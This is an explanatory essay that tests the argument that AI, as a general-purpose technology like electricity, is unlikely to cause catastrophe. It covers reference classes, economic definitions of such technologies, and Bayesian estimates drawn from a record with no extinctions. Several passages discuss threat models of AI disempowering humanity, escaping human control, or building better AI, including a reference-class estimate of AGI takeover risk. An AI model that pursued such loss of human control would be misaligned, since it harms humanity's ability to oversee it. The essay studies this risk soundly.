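# General-purpose technologies as a reference class for AI catastrophe risk

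## The argument and the terms it uses

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions in the fields that adopt it. Electricity is the usual example, and computing and the internet are two others. Such technologies changed how people work, travel, trade and fight. Some helped armies kill more people, and some polluted the air and water. But humanity survived all of them, and people still run the world.

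Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to join this group, and some take comfort from the company it would keep. If electricity and computing did not end in catastrophe, they reason, AI probably won't either. The reasoning usually takes up a sentence or two. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology.
2. No general-purpose technology has caused the extinction or the disempowerment of humanity.
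3. The frequency of an outcome in a class of past cases is a fair guide to the next member of the class, unless someone shows a relevant difference between the new case and the old ones.
4. No one has shown a relevant difference between AI and earlier general-purpose technologies.

Therefore the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe is low.

Premise 1 is a claim about what kind of thing AI is, and premise 2 is a claim about history. The step from the record of past technologies to a conclusion about AI, the *transfer*, depends on premises 3 and 4. Much of the dispute is about the word "unless" in premise 3, because it puts the burden of proof on the people who are worried. Someone who thinks the burden should fall on the people building AI, for example because nobody could undo a mistake, can accept the first two premises without accepting the third.

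"Low" is also vague. In the spring of 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. One sceptical participant wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A small probability may still matter when the outcome is the death of everyone, so the argument can show that the probability is small without settling whether it is small enough to ignore.

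### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster groups with a new case to predict its outcome. The base rate is how often a given outcome occurred in that class.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor illustrate both with car insurance in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. An insurer can't know whether a new customer will crash, so it looks at what happened to other drivers in the same city. Suppose 50 out of every 1,000 had an accident last year. The base rate is then 5%, which becomes the insurer's first estimate for the new customer. If the customer is nineteen and drives a sports car, the insurer can narrow the class to young drivers of fast cars, and the estimate might rise to 12%. Neither class is the "true" one; the narrower class resembles the customer more closely but contains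 fewer drivers, so chance affects its accident rate more. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the choice of data might change an estimate of accident risk by 20% or so, an error insurers can tolerate.

Forecasters have good reasons to start from a number like this before they consider the details of a case. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he learned one of them. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making in Israel. After about a year, he asked each member to write down how long the draft would take to finish, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared. Fox estimated that about 40% had never finished, and he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years. He also rated Kahneman's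 team as slightly below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The book took another eight years, and the ministry never used it.

Kahneman says the team first took the inside view, extrapolating from their own plan and progress. To take the outside view, a forecaster initially ignores the plan and looks at what happened to similar projects. This gives a baseline prediction, which is the prediction someone would make about a case if they knew only its category. The forecaster then adjusts it up or down using the details of the case. Kahneman attributes the close match between Fox's figures and the eventual eight years to luck. He defends the method on more general grounds, saying it shows roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen".

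*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes the underlying habit. Decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, and when they predict from plans and scenarios they are too optimistic. This should make anyone who says that AI is like nothing before it uneasy, since people have said the same of many things that turned out to be ordinary. But the planners in these cases were too optimistic, whereas the argument about AI applies the outside view to people who are supposedly too pessimistic. That is a fair use of the method if detailed stories of disaster mislead readers in the way that detailed plans mislead planners. They may well do so, since a vivid scenario can lead people to neglect statistics whether it is hopeful or frightening, but evidence about late textbooks does not establish this.

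Better evidence that base rates help comes from forecasting tournaments, in which people assign probabilities to future events and are scored against what happened. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on four years of tournaments sponsored by US intelligence agencies. The researchers randomly assigned some forecasters to a training module of less than an hour, which taught, among other things, the use of comparison classes, another name for reference classes. The trained forecasters scored 6 to 11% better than the untrained on the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome.

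In the fourth year, the trained forecasters also ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in each explanation. The forecasts they explained using comparison classes were the most accurate. This result is only a correlation, because the forecasters chose when to use a comparison class and may have done so when a good one was available.

Forecasters in these tournaments answered questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date, or whether anyone would enforce a no-fly zone over Syria. Some of these events looked unique when the forecasters first met them, and comparison classes still helped, which counts against the claim that a new thing has no precedents. But the questions resolved soon enough for organisers to score them, and events of the same broad kind had happened before. Nobody has scored, or could score, a forecast of human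 extinction.

Choosing a reference class takes judgment even for ordinary political events. Tetlock's example, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote, is the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left. A forecaster could treat the case as a failed negotiation, a state withdrawing from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, and each class might have a different base rate. Classifying AI as a general-purpose technology, as Premise 1 does, is a choice of this kind. The label may be accurate without being the most useful one for predicting a catastrophe, just as "resident of this city" may accurately describe a drunk driver but isn't the most useful class for predicting whether he will crash.

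### Four levels of harm

The argument's conclusion refers to a "catastrophe", but premise 2 refers to extinction and disempowerment. These are different outcomes, and the record of past technologies looks quite different depending on which one is meant.

| Level | What it means | Has a general-purpose technology caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | The death of all humans | No |
| Disempowerment | Humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, with or without mass death | No |
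| Mass-death catastrophe | An event that kills at least 1% of humanity within ten years | Disputed: the answer depends on how much of the killing in industrial war to blame on technology |
| Lesser large-scale harm | Serious damage to many people that falls short of the levels above | Yes, repeatedly |

The top level is not in dispute. Disempowerment needs a little more care, because some peoples have used ships, guns and railways to subjugate others, and the conquered lost control completely. But that control passed to other humans, so humanity as a whole kept it.

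At the next level of severity down, general-purpose technologies no longer have a clearly clean record. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) puts the toll of the Second World War at around seven percent of Europe's population. Europe then held roughly a quarter of the world's people, so the European dead came to more than 1.5% of humanity in six years, not counting deaths in China and the rest of Asia. The war was a mass-death catastrophe by a wide margin, and its armies relied on engines, electricity and industrial chemistry. Whether those technologies caused it is disputable, since the same essay points out that the Thirty Years' War killed about the same share of Europe in the seventeenth century with pikes and muskets. The record stays clean at this level only if one blames wars on governments and not also on the means of killing.

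At the lowest level, premise 2 would be plainly false. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) lists the problems that history suggests a new technology will bring: financial bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, and an early period of danger before regulation catches up, as in American coal mining and meatpacking. At this level, the same base-rate reasoning gives the opposite result, because if AI resembles its predecessors, it will probably do large-scale harm of this sort, as they did.

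The argument is valid only if "catastrophe" in the conclusion means extinction or disempowerment. People often use the word for anything from a stock-market crash to human extinction, so it is easy to establish the premise for the most severe outcomes and then apply the conclusion to milder ones as well.

The study by Rosenberg and colleagues gives an idea of how much the choice of level matters to forecasters today. They defined an "existential catastrophe" as extinction or a collapse that would keep either the world economy or the human population tiny for a million years. This definition leaves out part of what disempowerment covers, such as a world of well-fed people whose machines made all the decisions. The sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), ended with a median probability of 0.12% that AI would cause such a catastrophe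 by 2100. The median in the concerned group, made up of specialists, was 20%.

The researchers then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the world's population and very low human well-being. The median was now 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Each group had only eleven members, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but medians that had differed by more than a hundredfold were now close. The longer period and the wider set of harms each explain part of the change. The sceptics also expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median date of 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned, though not every participant would have considered this a bad outcome. Still, someone can think extinction this century is unlikely and be much more worried about what happens later.

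### Who argues this way, and who objects

The best short statement of the argument comes from one of its critics, the blogger Scott Alexander. In his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he imagined an opponent who counts "a hundred major inventions since agriculture", notes that humanity survived them all, and puts the base rate of extinction by invention at about 0%. This version uses a broader class than general-purpose technologies and covers only extinction. Alexander countered that a sapient species has given rise to a more intelligent successor about a dozen times and been wiped out by it every time, which gives a base rate of about 100%.

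Alexander argued that neither count settles anything until someone explains why one class fits AI better than the other. Readers of the forum LessWrong call swapping such counts "reference class tennis." Alexander put the chance of human extinction from AI at 33%.

He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, whose essay later appeared in The Free Press as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen had pointed to fire, the printing press and fossil fuels, whose long-run effects nobody foresaw, and concluded that existential risk from AI was a distant possibility like any other imagined future. Cowen's argument is close to the four-premise argument, but he stressed how little anyone can predict, while premise 3 requires the past to be a good guide. The base-rate reading was one of three that Astral Codex Ten tried when making sense of the essay, and it is the most charitable to Cowen.

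Palladium makes a related argument, easily confused with this one, based on failed predictions. Nuclear war, overpopulation, pollution and global warming were each supposed to destroy civilization, and none has. The reference class there consists of predictions, and their poor record is evidence about the people who make them. That record may lower one's trust in the latest warning, but it does not show that the technology in question is safe, and the essay itself allows that each prediction needs to be judged on its own reasoning.

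Narayanan and Kapoor reject the inference from a base rate, although in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* they group AI with electricity and the internet and describe it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction from AI has no usable reference class, and that the industrial revolution, among other candidates, does not help in judging whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine. They want governments to set aside the frightening numbers because no sound method supports them, and a reassuring number taken from the history of electricity would fail by the same standard. Their own confidence must come from elsewhere, chiefly from their views on control and on how slowly societies adopt new tools.

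Most other objectors dispute premise 4 and say that the relevant difference is obvious. Thompson describes a camp that expects AI systems to build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, as cars and power stations never did. The concerned participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues thought a sufficiently advanced system very likely to develop dangerous goals. They started from a different historical precedent, that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and the large mammals there died out. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, each side could summarise the other's case well, but their views had converged very little. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics'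 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

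## What makes a technology general-purpose, and whether AI qualifies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a 1995 paper about economic growth. As Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) summarise it in *General Purpose Technologies*, such a technology meets three criteria:

1. Pervasive use: it spreads to most sectors of the economy.
2. Continuing improvement: it keeps getting better, which keeps lowering its users' costs.
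3. Complementary invention: it makes it easier to invent and produce other things.

Electricity meets all of them. In 1894 it supplied about 1% of the power in the median American manufacturing industry, and by 1929, when adoption levelled off, it had spread through every branch of manufacturing that Jovanovic and Rousseau tracked. It improved as dynamos replaced magnetos and as transformers and transmission lines carried current further from the power station. Many other inventions depended on it, including household refrigerators, washing machines and computers. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, 2018) gives the example of factories that put a motor on each machine and could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, though most took decades to do so.

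Computing, which Jovanovic and Rousseau group with software as information technology, spread more slowly than electricity, but its price fell at least a hundred times as fast, and patents and trademarks surged more strongly during its rise. Jovanovic and Rousseau also concede that most technologies have each of the three traits to some extent, so a general-purpose technology differs from the rest only in degree. Economists have set very different thresholds for what qualifies.

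### The list of 24 and its rivals

The best-known long list comes from *Economic Transformations*, a 2005 book by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar. It has 24 entries.

| Period | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Before 1000 BC | Domestication of plants, domestication of animals, smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Middle Ages to the 16th century | Water wheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing |
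| Late 18th and 19th centuries | Steam engine, factory system, railway, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
| 20th century | Automobile, airplane, mass production, computer, lean production, internet, biotechnology |
| 21st century | Nanotechnology |

Some of these are ways of organising work. Lean production, for instance, is the low-inventory style of manufacturing that Japanese carmakers developed.

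Other economists recognise only a handful. Jovanovic and Rousseau name steam, electricity, internal combustion and information technology as the usual candidates, but measure only electricity and information technology in detail. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, uses steam, electricity, and information and communications technology. Bekar and colleagues defend the longer list, arguing that several general-purpose technologies are usually in use at once and that economists should study how they compete and combine. This is a good reason for growth theorists to prefer a long list, but it is irrelevant to which list is better for predicting a catastrophe.

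The length of a list also depends on how finely its makers divide technologies. The steam engine, the railway and the iron steamship have separate entries among the 24, although the railway and the steamship owed their success to steam engines. The automobile and the airplane are also listed separately from the internal combustion engine. Counting these vehicles with their engines, and the internet with the computer, would reduce the list to 19. One could also lengthen it by counting the dynamo, the transformer and the transmission line separately, but Bekar and colleagues advise against this because they see the technology as the whole body of knowledge about generating and distributing electric power. The record contains no extinction however the technologies are divided, but the division changes the number of cases available for calculating a probability.

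Whether AI counts as a separate general-purpose technology also depends on how finely a list divides technologies. Because AI runs on computers, a coarse list could treat it as the latest stage of computing rather than a new case. According to an IMF article (2025), AI is probably a distinct general-purpose technology because it opens fundamentally new possibilities for producing goods and services. *Artificial Intelligence’s New Clothes?* (2021) proposes classifying AI instead as a "large technical system", a term that historians of technology have used for things like power grids.

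### Hard cases

In a 2006 review of *Economic Transformations*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr asked why ships are on the list when the screw, which is part of almost every machine, is not. He also doubted that "factory production" is specific enough to be called a technique. Bekar and colleagues have since set out a stricter test of six characteristics, one of which is that the technology has no close substitutes. This excludes trivial cases such as the felt-tipped pen. But Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, reject that requirement because electricity would fail it, since gas and electricity companies competed hard for the household market in the 1930s. Bekar and colleagues say that lasers pass the six-part test, yet lasers aren't among the 24 technologies on the list.

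Most of these disputes matter little for catastrophe risk, because they concern technologies, such as the screw, that nobody expects to end civilization. The list's treatment of technologies that are dangerous or behave unusually matters more. It includes domesticated animals, which are its clearest example of a technology with aims of its own. It has no entry for the telegraph, but the telegraph was an early use of electricity and can be counted under that entry. It omits gunpowder, nuclear fission and industrial chemistry.

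The case for leaving out fission is that its uses are few. As Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) observe in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, most people would agree that nuclear weapons transformed warfare and international relations, but neither the weapons nor nuclear power broadly count as general-purpose. Even this isn't unanimous. The economist Vernon Ruttan included nuclear energy among six general-purpose technologies in his 2006 book *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?*

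Chemistry has a better claim to being a general-purpose technology. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists chemical engineering alongside steam engines, electricity and the internet. The economists Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas measured how general inventions were by the range of industries whose later patents cited them, and found that chemical inventions scored higher than electrical ones. Bekar and colleagues reply that patents are a poor measure because inventors who rely on electricity rarely cite it. Their objection supports keeping electricity on the list despite its lower score, but doesn't justify excluding chemistry.

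Adding fission, gunpowder and chemistry to the list of general-purpose technologies would add no cases of extinction or disempowerment. But it would make the record less reassuring, because the list would then include weapons that governments built to destroy whole cities and still keep ready. Economists leave fission out because its uses are narrow, without considering whether it is safe. A definition that requires many uses across the economy tends to exclude technologies used mainly for killing, regardless of how much harm they did. Some of the reassurance in premise 2 therefore comes from how economists defined the category.

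Having many peaceful uses does not keep a technology out of war. This weakens the argument that the boundary is fair because AI, if it has many peaceful uses, belongs with electricity and not with the bomb. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot average income and war-making capacity over four thousand years, and both rise sharply with the industrial revolution. Older entries on the list also did harm. The three-masted ship made possible the European colonisation of the Americas and carried enslaved people there from West Africa. It is much too early to say that biotechnology and nanotechnology have clean records.

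### How AI measures up

When Eloundou and colleagues argued in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) that language models were general-purpose technologies, they had to use job descriptions to estimate how widely the models could be used. Economists can now observe how people use them. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper from November, concludes that AI appears to meet all three criteria.

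Pervasive use is the criterion that AI least clearly meets. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing fast among consumers and firms, but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Brainard (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts, and Monetary Policy*, likewise saw the "hallmarks" of a general-purpose technology in AI but described its spread as at an early stage. Limited adoption so far needn't count against AI, since Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the electrical era to the year when electricity reached 1% of power in the median industry, 35 years before adoption levelled off. Still, in late 2026, some of the evidence for AI's pervasiveness shows only that most of the economy is likely to use it, not that most of the economy already does.

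The evidence of improvement is much stronger. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, developers can get the same result two years later with about a ninth of the computing. The models are also completing longer and longer software tasks. Carollo and colleagues warn that such measurements are hard to translate into productivity at work, but the criterion only requires the technology to keep getting better and cheaper, which AI plainly does.

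AI has also prompted plenty of complementary inventions, including the coding assistants, search tools and specialised chips that companies have built around the models. Carollo and colleagues add that AI already seems to be speeding up research directly, citing AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, and OpenAI's 2026 work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The IMF article goes further and calls AI "a new method of invention". Crafts uses almost the same phrase for the essence of the first industrial revolution, which he thinks mattered more for how it changed invention than for any rapid early gain in productivity.

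Some of this invention feeds back into AI, as researchers use AI coding tools to speed up their work on the next models. This is fair evidence for Thompson's camp, which expects AI to build better AI. But the loop isn't entirely new. Bekar and colleagues note that engineers use computers to develop new chips, which then go into better computers. People made the decisions at each step of that older loop. How many of those decisions they will hand over to AI is a separate question from whether AI is general-purpose.

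### The productivity figures

If AI is transforming the economy, one might expect to see it in output per hour of work, but so far the signs are faint. Much of AI's visible economic effect comes from spending on it, which would raise demand for a while even if the new data centres turned out to be useless. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to estimate the effect of this spending. Investment in data centres and their equipment had reached about $840 billion a year, but because most of it went on imports, it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when combined with the accompanying stock-market boom. Furman thinks AI is also beginning to make workers more productive, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

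US labour productivity grew by an average of 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% a year after that, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) by ITIF, a Washington think tank. Growth has picked up in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread.

Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the more hopeful view that AI's productivity gains started to arrive in 2025. This view rests on the "J-curve", an idea from the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, which the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics (2026) has also applied to AI. Firms that adopt a new technology first spend time and money on retraining and reorganising. Official statistics miss much of the value they are building up, so measured productivity falls before it rises. But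 most of the recent pickup in productivity seems to have come too early to be caused by generative AI, which weakens the case that the rise is well under way.

None of these numbers can settle whether AI is general-purpose. Bekar and colleagues leave productivity out of their definition. They cite lasers, which spread across the economy without any visible slowdown or surge in productivity because they fitted into existing ways of working. Early theories predicted a slump followed by a boom, but later ones allow for either, both or neither. Disappointing statistics therefore don't count against premise 1, but this also makes the premise hard to refute. If slow growth can be explained as AI's early phase and fast growth as its arrival, productivity can't test the premise, and the case has to rest on the three criteria.

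AI meets those criteria well enough for premise 1 to be reasonable, and the premise may even be too modest. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies usually change societies gradually, but argues that if AI came to replace human labour in most fields, the closest precedents would be the Neolithic and industrial revolutions. ITIF expects much less change over the next decade. Both views are compatible with calling AI a general-purpose technology, because the label covers technologies that differ greatly in how much they change societies.

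### Usefulness and hazard

The main objection is that although AI is a general-purpose technology, we can't infer much from this about how dangerous it is. The three criteria concern economic usefulness, not how much damage a technology does when it fails, whether its owners can switch it off, or whether it can act without a person approving each step. Water and benzene are both long-used industrial solvents, and someone who knew only that couldn't tell which one causes leukaemia. AI could likewise meet every criterion that electricity meets and still differ from it in the ways that matter for safety.

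Bekar and colleagues deliberately define the class by technical characteristics rather than effects, so that economists can study the effects without having assumed them. The historian Alexander Field doubts that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to form a useful category, even for the study of growth. Bekar and colleagues respond that every theory leaves out some differences, and that this category has proved useful in models of growth. That is a sensible defence of using the category to explain growth. The category might also help to predict disasters, but that would need a separate argument.

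A defender of the base-rate argument can reply that pervasive use may make a technology safer, because millions of people notice when it goes wrong, and competitors, insurers, journalists and regulators all have reasons to investigate. General-purpose technologies also tend to start out crude and with few uses, so people encounter many of the early failures while the stakes are still low. Cave and colleagues give the railways as an example of correction. Railways controlled a bottleneck in transport, which led to a powerful cartel and then to the first effective antitrust laws. A weapon that a government develops in secret gets far less of this scrutiny, which is a reason to think that fission belongs in a different class.

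This reply works well for faults that appear often and do tolerable harm, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice. It works less well for a fault that appears only once a system is highly capable or has extensive access, because users of earlier versions won't have encountered it. Electricity took 35 years to go from 1% of factory power to its plateau, whereas AI companies replace their models so quickly that some of what users learn about one may not apply to the next. AI has many users, but Carollo and colleagues note that a handful of companies dominate the training of models in the United States, so most of the people who could spot a problem see only the finished product.

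Wide use can also make a mistake harder to undo. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that trying to eliminate electricity today would very probably cause catastrophic loss of life, because health care and trade depend on it. Engineers can repair a power grid while people keep using it. If a society came to depend on AI as much, it could not safely switch AI off, so it would have to repair any faults while still using it, which might not be possible for every fault.

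## Turning a record with no extinctions into a probability

A defender of the base-rate argument can point to the 24 general-purpose technologies listed by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, none of which caused human extinction. The observed frequency is 0%, but that doesn't make the probability zero for the next one. Three rolls of a die produce no six more often than not, even though the die has one. If each general-purpose technology had a 1 in 24 chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving all 24 would be (23/24)^24, or about 36%. A record with no extinctions would therefore be unsurprising even if every new technology were extremely dangerous.

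Doctors often face this problem. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) uses the example of a contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. A group of 167 patients given the old agent would also have no serious reactions about 78% of the time, so this record is only weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

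Statisticians have two main ways to get a probability from a record with no extinctions. They can find the highest risk at which such a record would still be plausible, or they can combine the record with a prior, which is a probability assigned before seeing the evidence.

### An upper bound

Let p be the unknown chance that a general-purpose technology causes extinction, and assume for now that p is the same for all of them and that the cases are independent. The chance that one technology does not cause extinction is 1 − p, and the chance that n in a row do not is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

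(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 24 cases, the upper bound on p is 11.7%. If p were higher, the chance of at least one extinction among the 24 would have been more than 95%.

For longer records the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it to surgeons who have done a procedure more than 30 times without a disastrous complication. With only three cases the rule gives 100%, so short records need the exact formula.

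Treating the bound as an estimate of p can cause mistakes. Smith's newborn daughter Casey was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. When Winkler and his co-authors used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, the chance that Casey had the disorder was 1.8%. When they used their best estimate of that rate, it was 5.3%. The bound looked cautious but understated the chance of disease. Quoting 11.7% as the probability that the next technology will end humanity would be the same kind of mistake, though here it would exaggerate the danger.

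### Combining the record with a prior

A best estimate needs a prior. Because p could be anything from 0 to 1, the prior has to spread its probability over that whole range. Statisticians usually choose a Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), whose height at each value of p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1). Updating it takes four steps:

1. If k of the n technologies caused extinction, the probability of that record, for a given p, is proportional to p^k × (1−p)^(n−k).
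2. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability. Adding the exponents gives p^(a+k−1) × (1−p)^(b+n−k−1).
3. This has the same form as the prior, so the posterior, meaning the distribution after the evidence, is Beta(a+k, b+n−k).
4. The mean of any Beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of both, so the posterior mean is (k+a)/(n+a+b).

The posterior mean is the probability that the next technology will cause extinction. The numbers *a* and *b* work like counts of imaginary earlier technologies that did and did not cause extinction, respectively. The forecaster then adds the real cases to these counts.

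Pierre-Simon Laplace set a and b to 1, which makes every value of p equally likely at the start. With no extinctions, the posterior mean is then 1/(n+2). The Jeffreys prior sets both to 0.5, which puts more probability near 0 and 1. With no extinctions, the posterior mean is then 1/(2n+2).

| Number of cases, all without an extinction | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (electricity, computing and the internet) | 20% | 12.5% | 63% |
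| 24 (the list by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar) | 3.8% | 2.0% | 11.7% |
| 100 (the "hundred major inventions" of Scott Alexander's imagined opponent) | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% |

A forecaster can learn very little from three cases. With 24, the estimate falls to a few percent, and even with a hundred inventions it is still 0.5% to 1%, which at least one sceptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues regarded as high. So a defender of the argument can't reach a negligible estimate by counting cases and applying either of these standard priors.

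The Jeffreys figures are roughly half of Laplace's, and statisticians disagree about which prior is better for this kind of problem. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) prefer Laplace's, one of only two common priors that agree with the rule of three. Choosing a different kind of prior can change the figures by much more than a factor of two.

### How much depends on the prior

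Statisticians call both priors "non-informative" because they are supposed to express ignorance. But both are symmetrical, so each starts with a 50% probability that p is above one half. Winkler and colleagues object that this is unrealistic for rare events. Before looking at any history, few people would think there was a 50% chance that most major technologies wipe out their inventors.

A sceptic might start instead from Beta(0.01, 0.99), which has a mean of 1%. After 24 cases without an extinction, the posterior mean is 0.01/25, or 0.04%, which is a fiftieth of the figure the Jeffreys prior gives for the same history.

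Most of that difference comes from the shape of the sceptic's prior, which gives about 87% of its probability to values of p below one in a million. A forecaster who started from the same mean of 1% but held to it more firmly, using Beta(1, 99), would end up at 1/124, or about 0.8%. The two forecasters' estimates would be the same before seeing the record but differ by a factor of twenty after it, because only the sceptic gave much probability to the risk being practically zero.

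The record is strong evidence against high values of p, but it can't settle their disagreement. If each technology had a 20% chance of causing extinction, all 24 would pass safely only about 0.5% of the time. They would all pass safely 79% of the time if the chance were 1%, and 99.8% if it were 0.01%. The clean record is therefore only about 1.3 times as probable under a 0.01% risk as under a 1% risk, so a forecaster who was unsure between those two beforehand should still be unsure.

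Another approach is to give some weight to the possibility that general-purpose technologies never cause extinction. Laplace's rule gives that possibility no weight, with the odd result that after 24 safe technologies, the chance that the next 25 will all be safe is only 50%. Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau (2023), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*, describe a remedy that the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932. It starts with a 50% probability that the event never happens and uses Laplace's prior for the other 50%. After n safe technologies, the probability that extinction never happens rises to (n+1)/(n+2), which is 96% for n = 24. The next technology can cause extinction only if extinction is possible, which has a probability of 1/(n+2). Laplace's rule then gives a 1/(n+2) chance that it does, so the overall probability is 1/(n+2)², or about 0.15% for n = 24. The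 chance that the next 25 technologies are all safe rises to 98%.

Haldane's prior suits a question such as Goldbach's conjecture, an unproved claim about even numbers that mathematicians have checked up to 4 × 10^18. Mathematics contains many exact laws, and the conjecture could be one of them. The prior is harder to justify for technologies, because no known law prevents an invention from killing everyone. A law that no technology can cause extinction would also cover AI, so giving it a 50% probability before looking at any past cases means assuming at least a 50% chance that AI can't cause extinction.

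Still, there are reasons to start well below 50%. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) point out in *Extinction of the human species* that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. The Victorian mathematician Augustus De Morgan, whom Wagenmakers and colleagues quote, noted that rules like Laplace's give only a minimum for the chance that a pattern will continue, which other knowledge can raise. But a forecaster who relies on such knowledge is reassured mostly by how hard it is to kill everyone, and comparatively little by the list of technologies. That difficulty is also much weaker evidence about disempowerment, which need not kill anyone.

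Winkler and colleagues could build a prior for the new contrast agent from the known risk of the old drug, which brought their estimate down to 0.022%, far below the rule-of-three bound of 1.8%. Forecasters of extinction have no comparable known risk from which to build a prior.

They also could not learn from experience whose prior was better. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* describes two hypothetical forecasters, one who always states the true probability and one who does the same but never goes below 1%. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under the Brier score, and about a hundred million under another common scoring rule. A forecaster who says 2% and one who says 0.04% could both have excellent records on ordinary questions, and those records would not show which was right about extinction.

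### An estimate from threatening inventions

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, made the most direct attempt to apply these formulas to AI. He wanted a starting estimate for the risk from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people in every domain. One of several reference classes he considered was past inventions that an observer at the time might reasonably have feared would cause extinction.

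Inventions that looked threatening form a different reference class from general-purpose technologies, and in one respect a better one, because it excludes harmless inventions such as the zip fastener. Including them would lengthen the record and lower the estimated probability of extinction without providing any evidence about dangerous technologies. The drawback is that someone has to decide which inventions would have looked threatening.

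Freitas-Groff worked from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and picked out every invention for which he could construct a story about how it might risk a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. He then counted in three ways. One count treated each invention separately, and another grouped them into distinct categories. For the third, he worked out what share of today's emerging technologies come with plausible claims of extinction risk, and used that share to estimate how many past technologies he would have found threatening. He applied the Jeffreys prior to each count, so his estimate was 1/(2+2n). He also calculated a 99% bound, 1 − 0.01^(1/n), above which a clean record would have had less than a 1% chance of occurring. These are his results for extinction within 50 years of a threatening invention, with the number of cases that his formulas imply:

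| Way of counting | Implied number of cases | Estimate | 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each threatening invention | 81 | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5.0% | 40% |
| Number projected from today's emerging technologies | About 7 | 6.3% | 49% |

The estimates differ tenfold, although every row uses the same prior, formula and history. Most of the difference comes from how the inventions are grouped. A forecaster who counts each invention separately gets a risk below 1%, while one who groups the same inventions into nine categories gets 5%.

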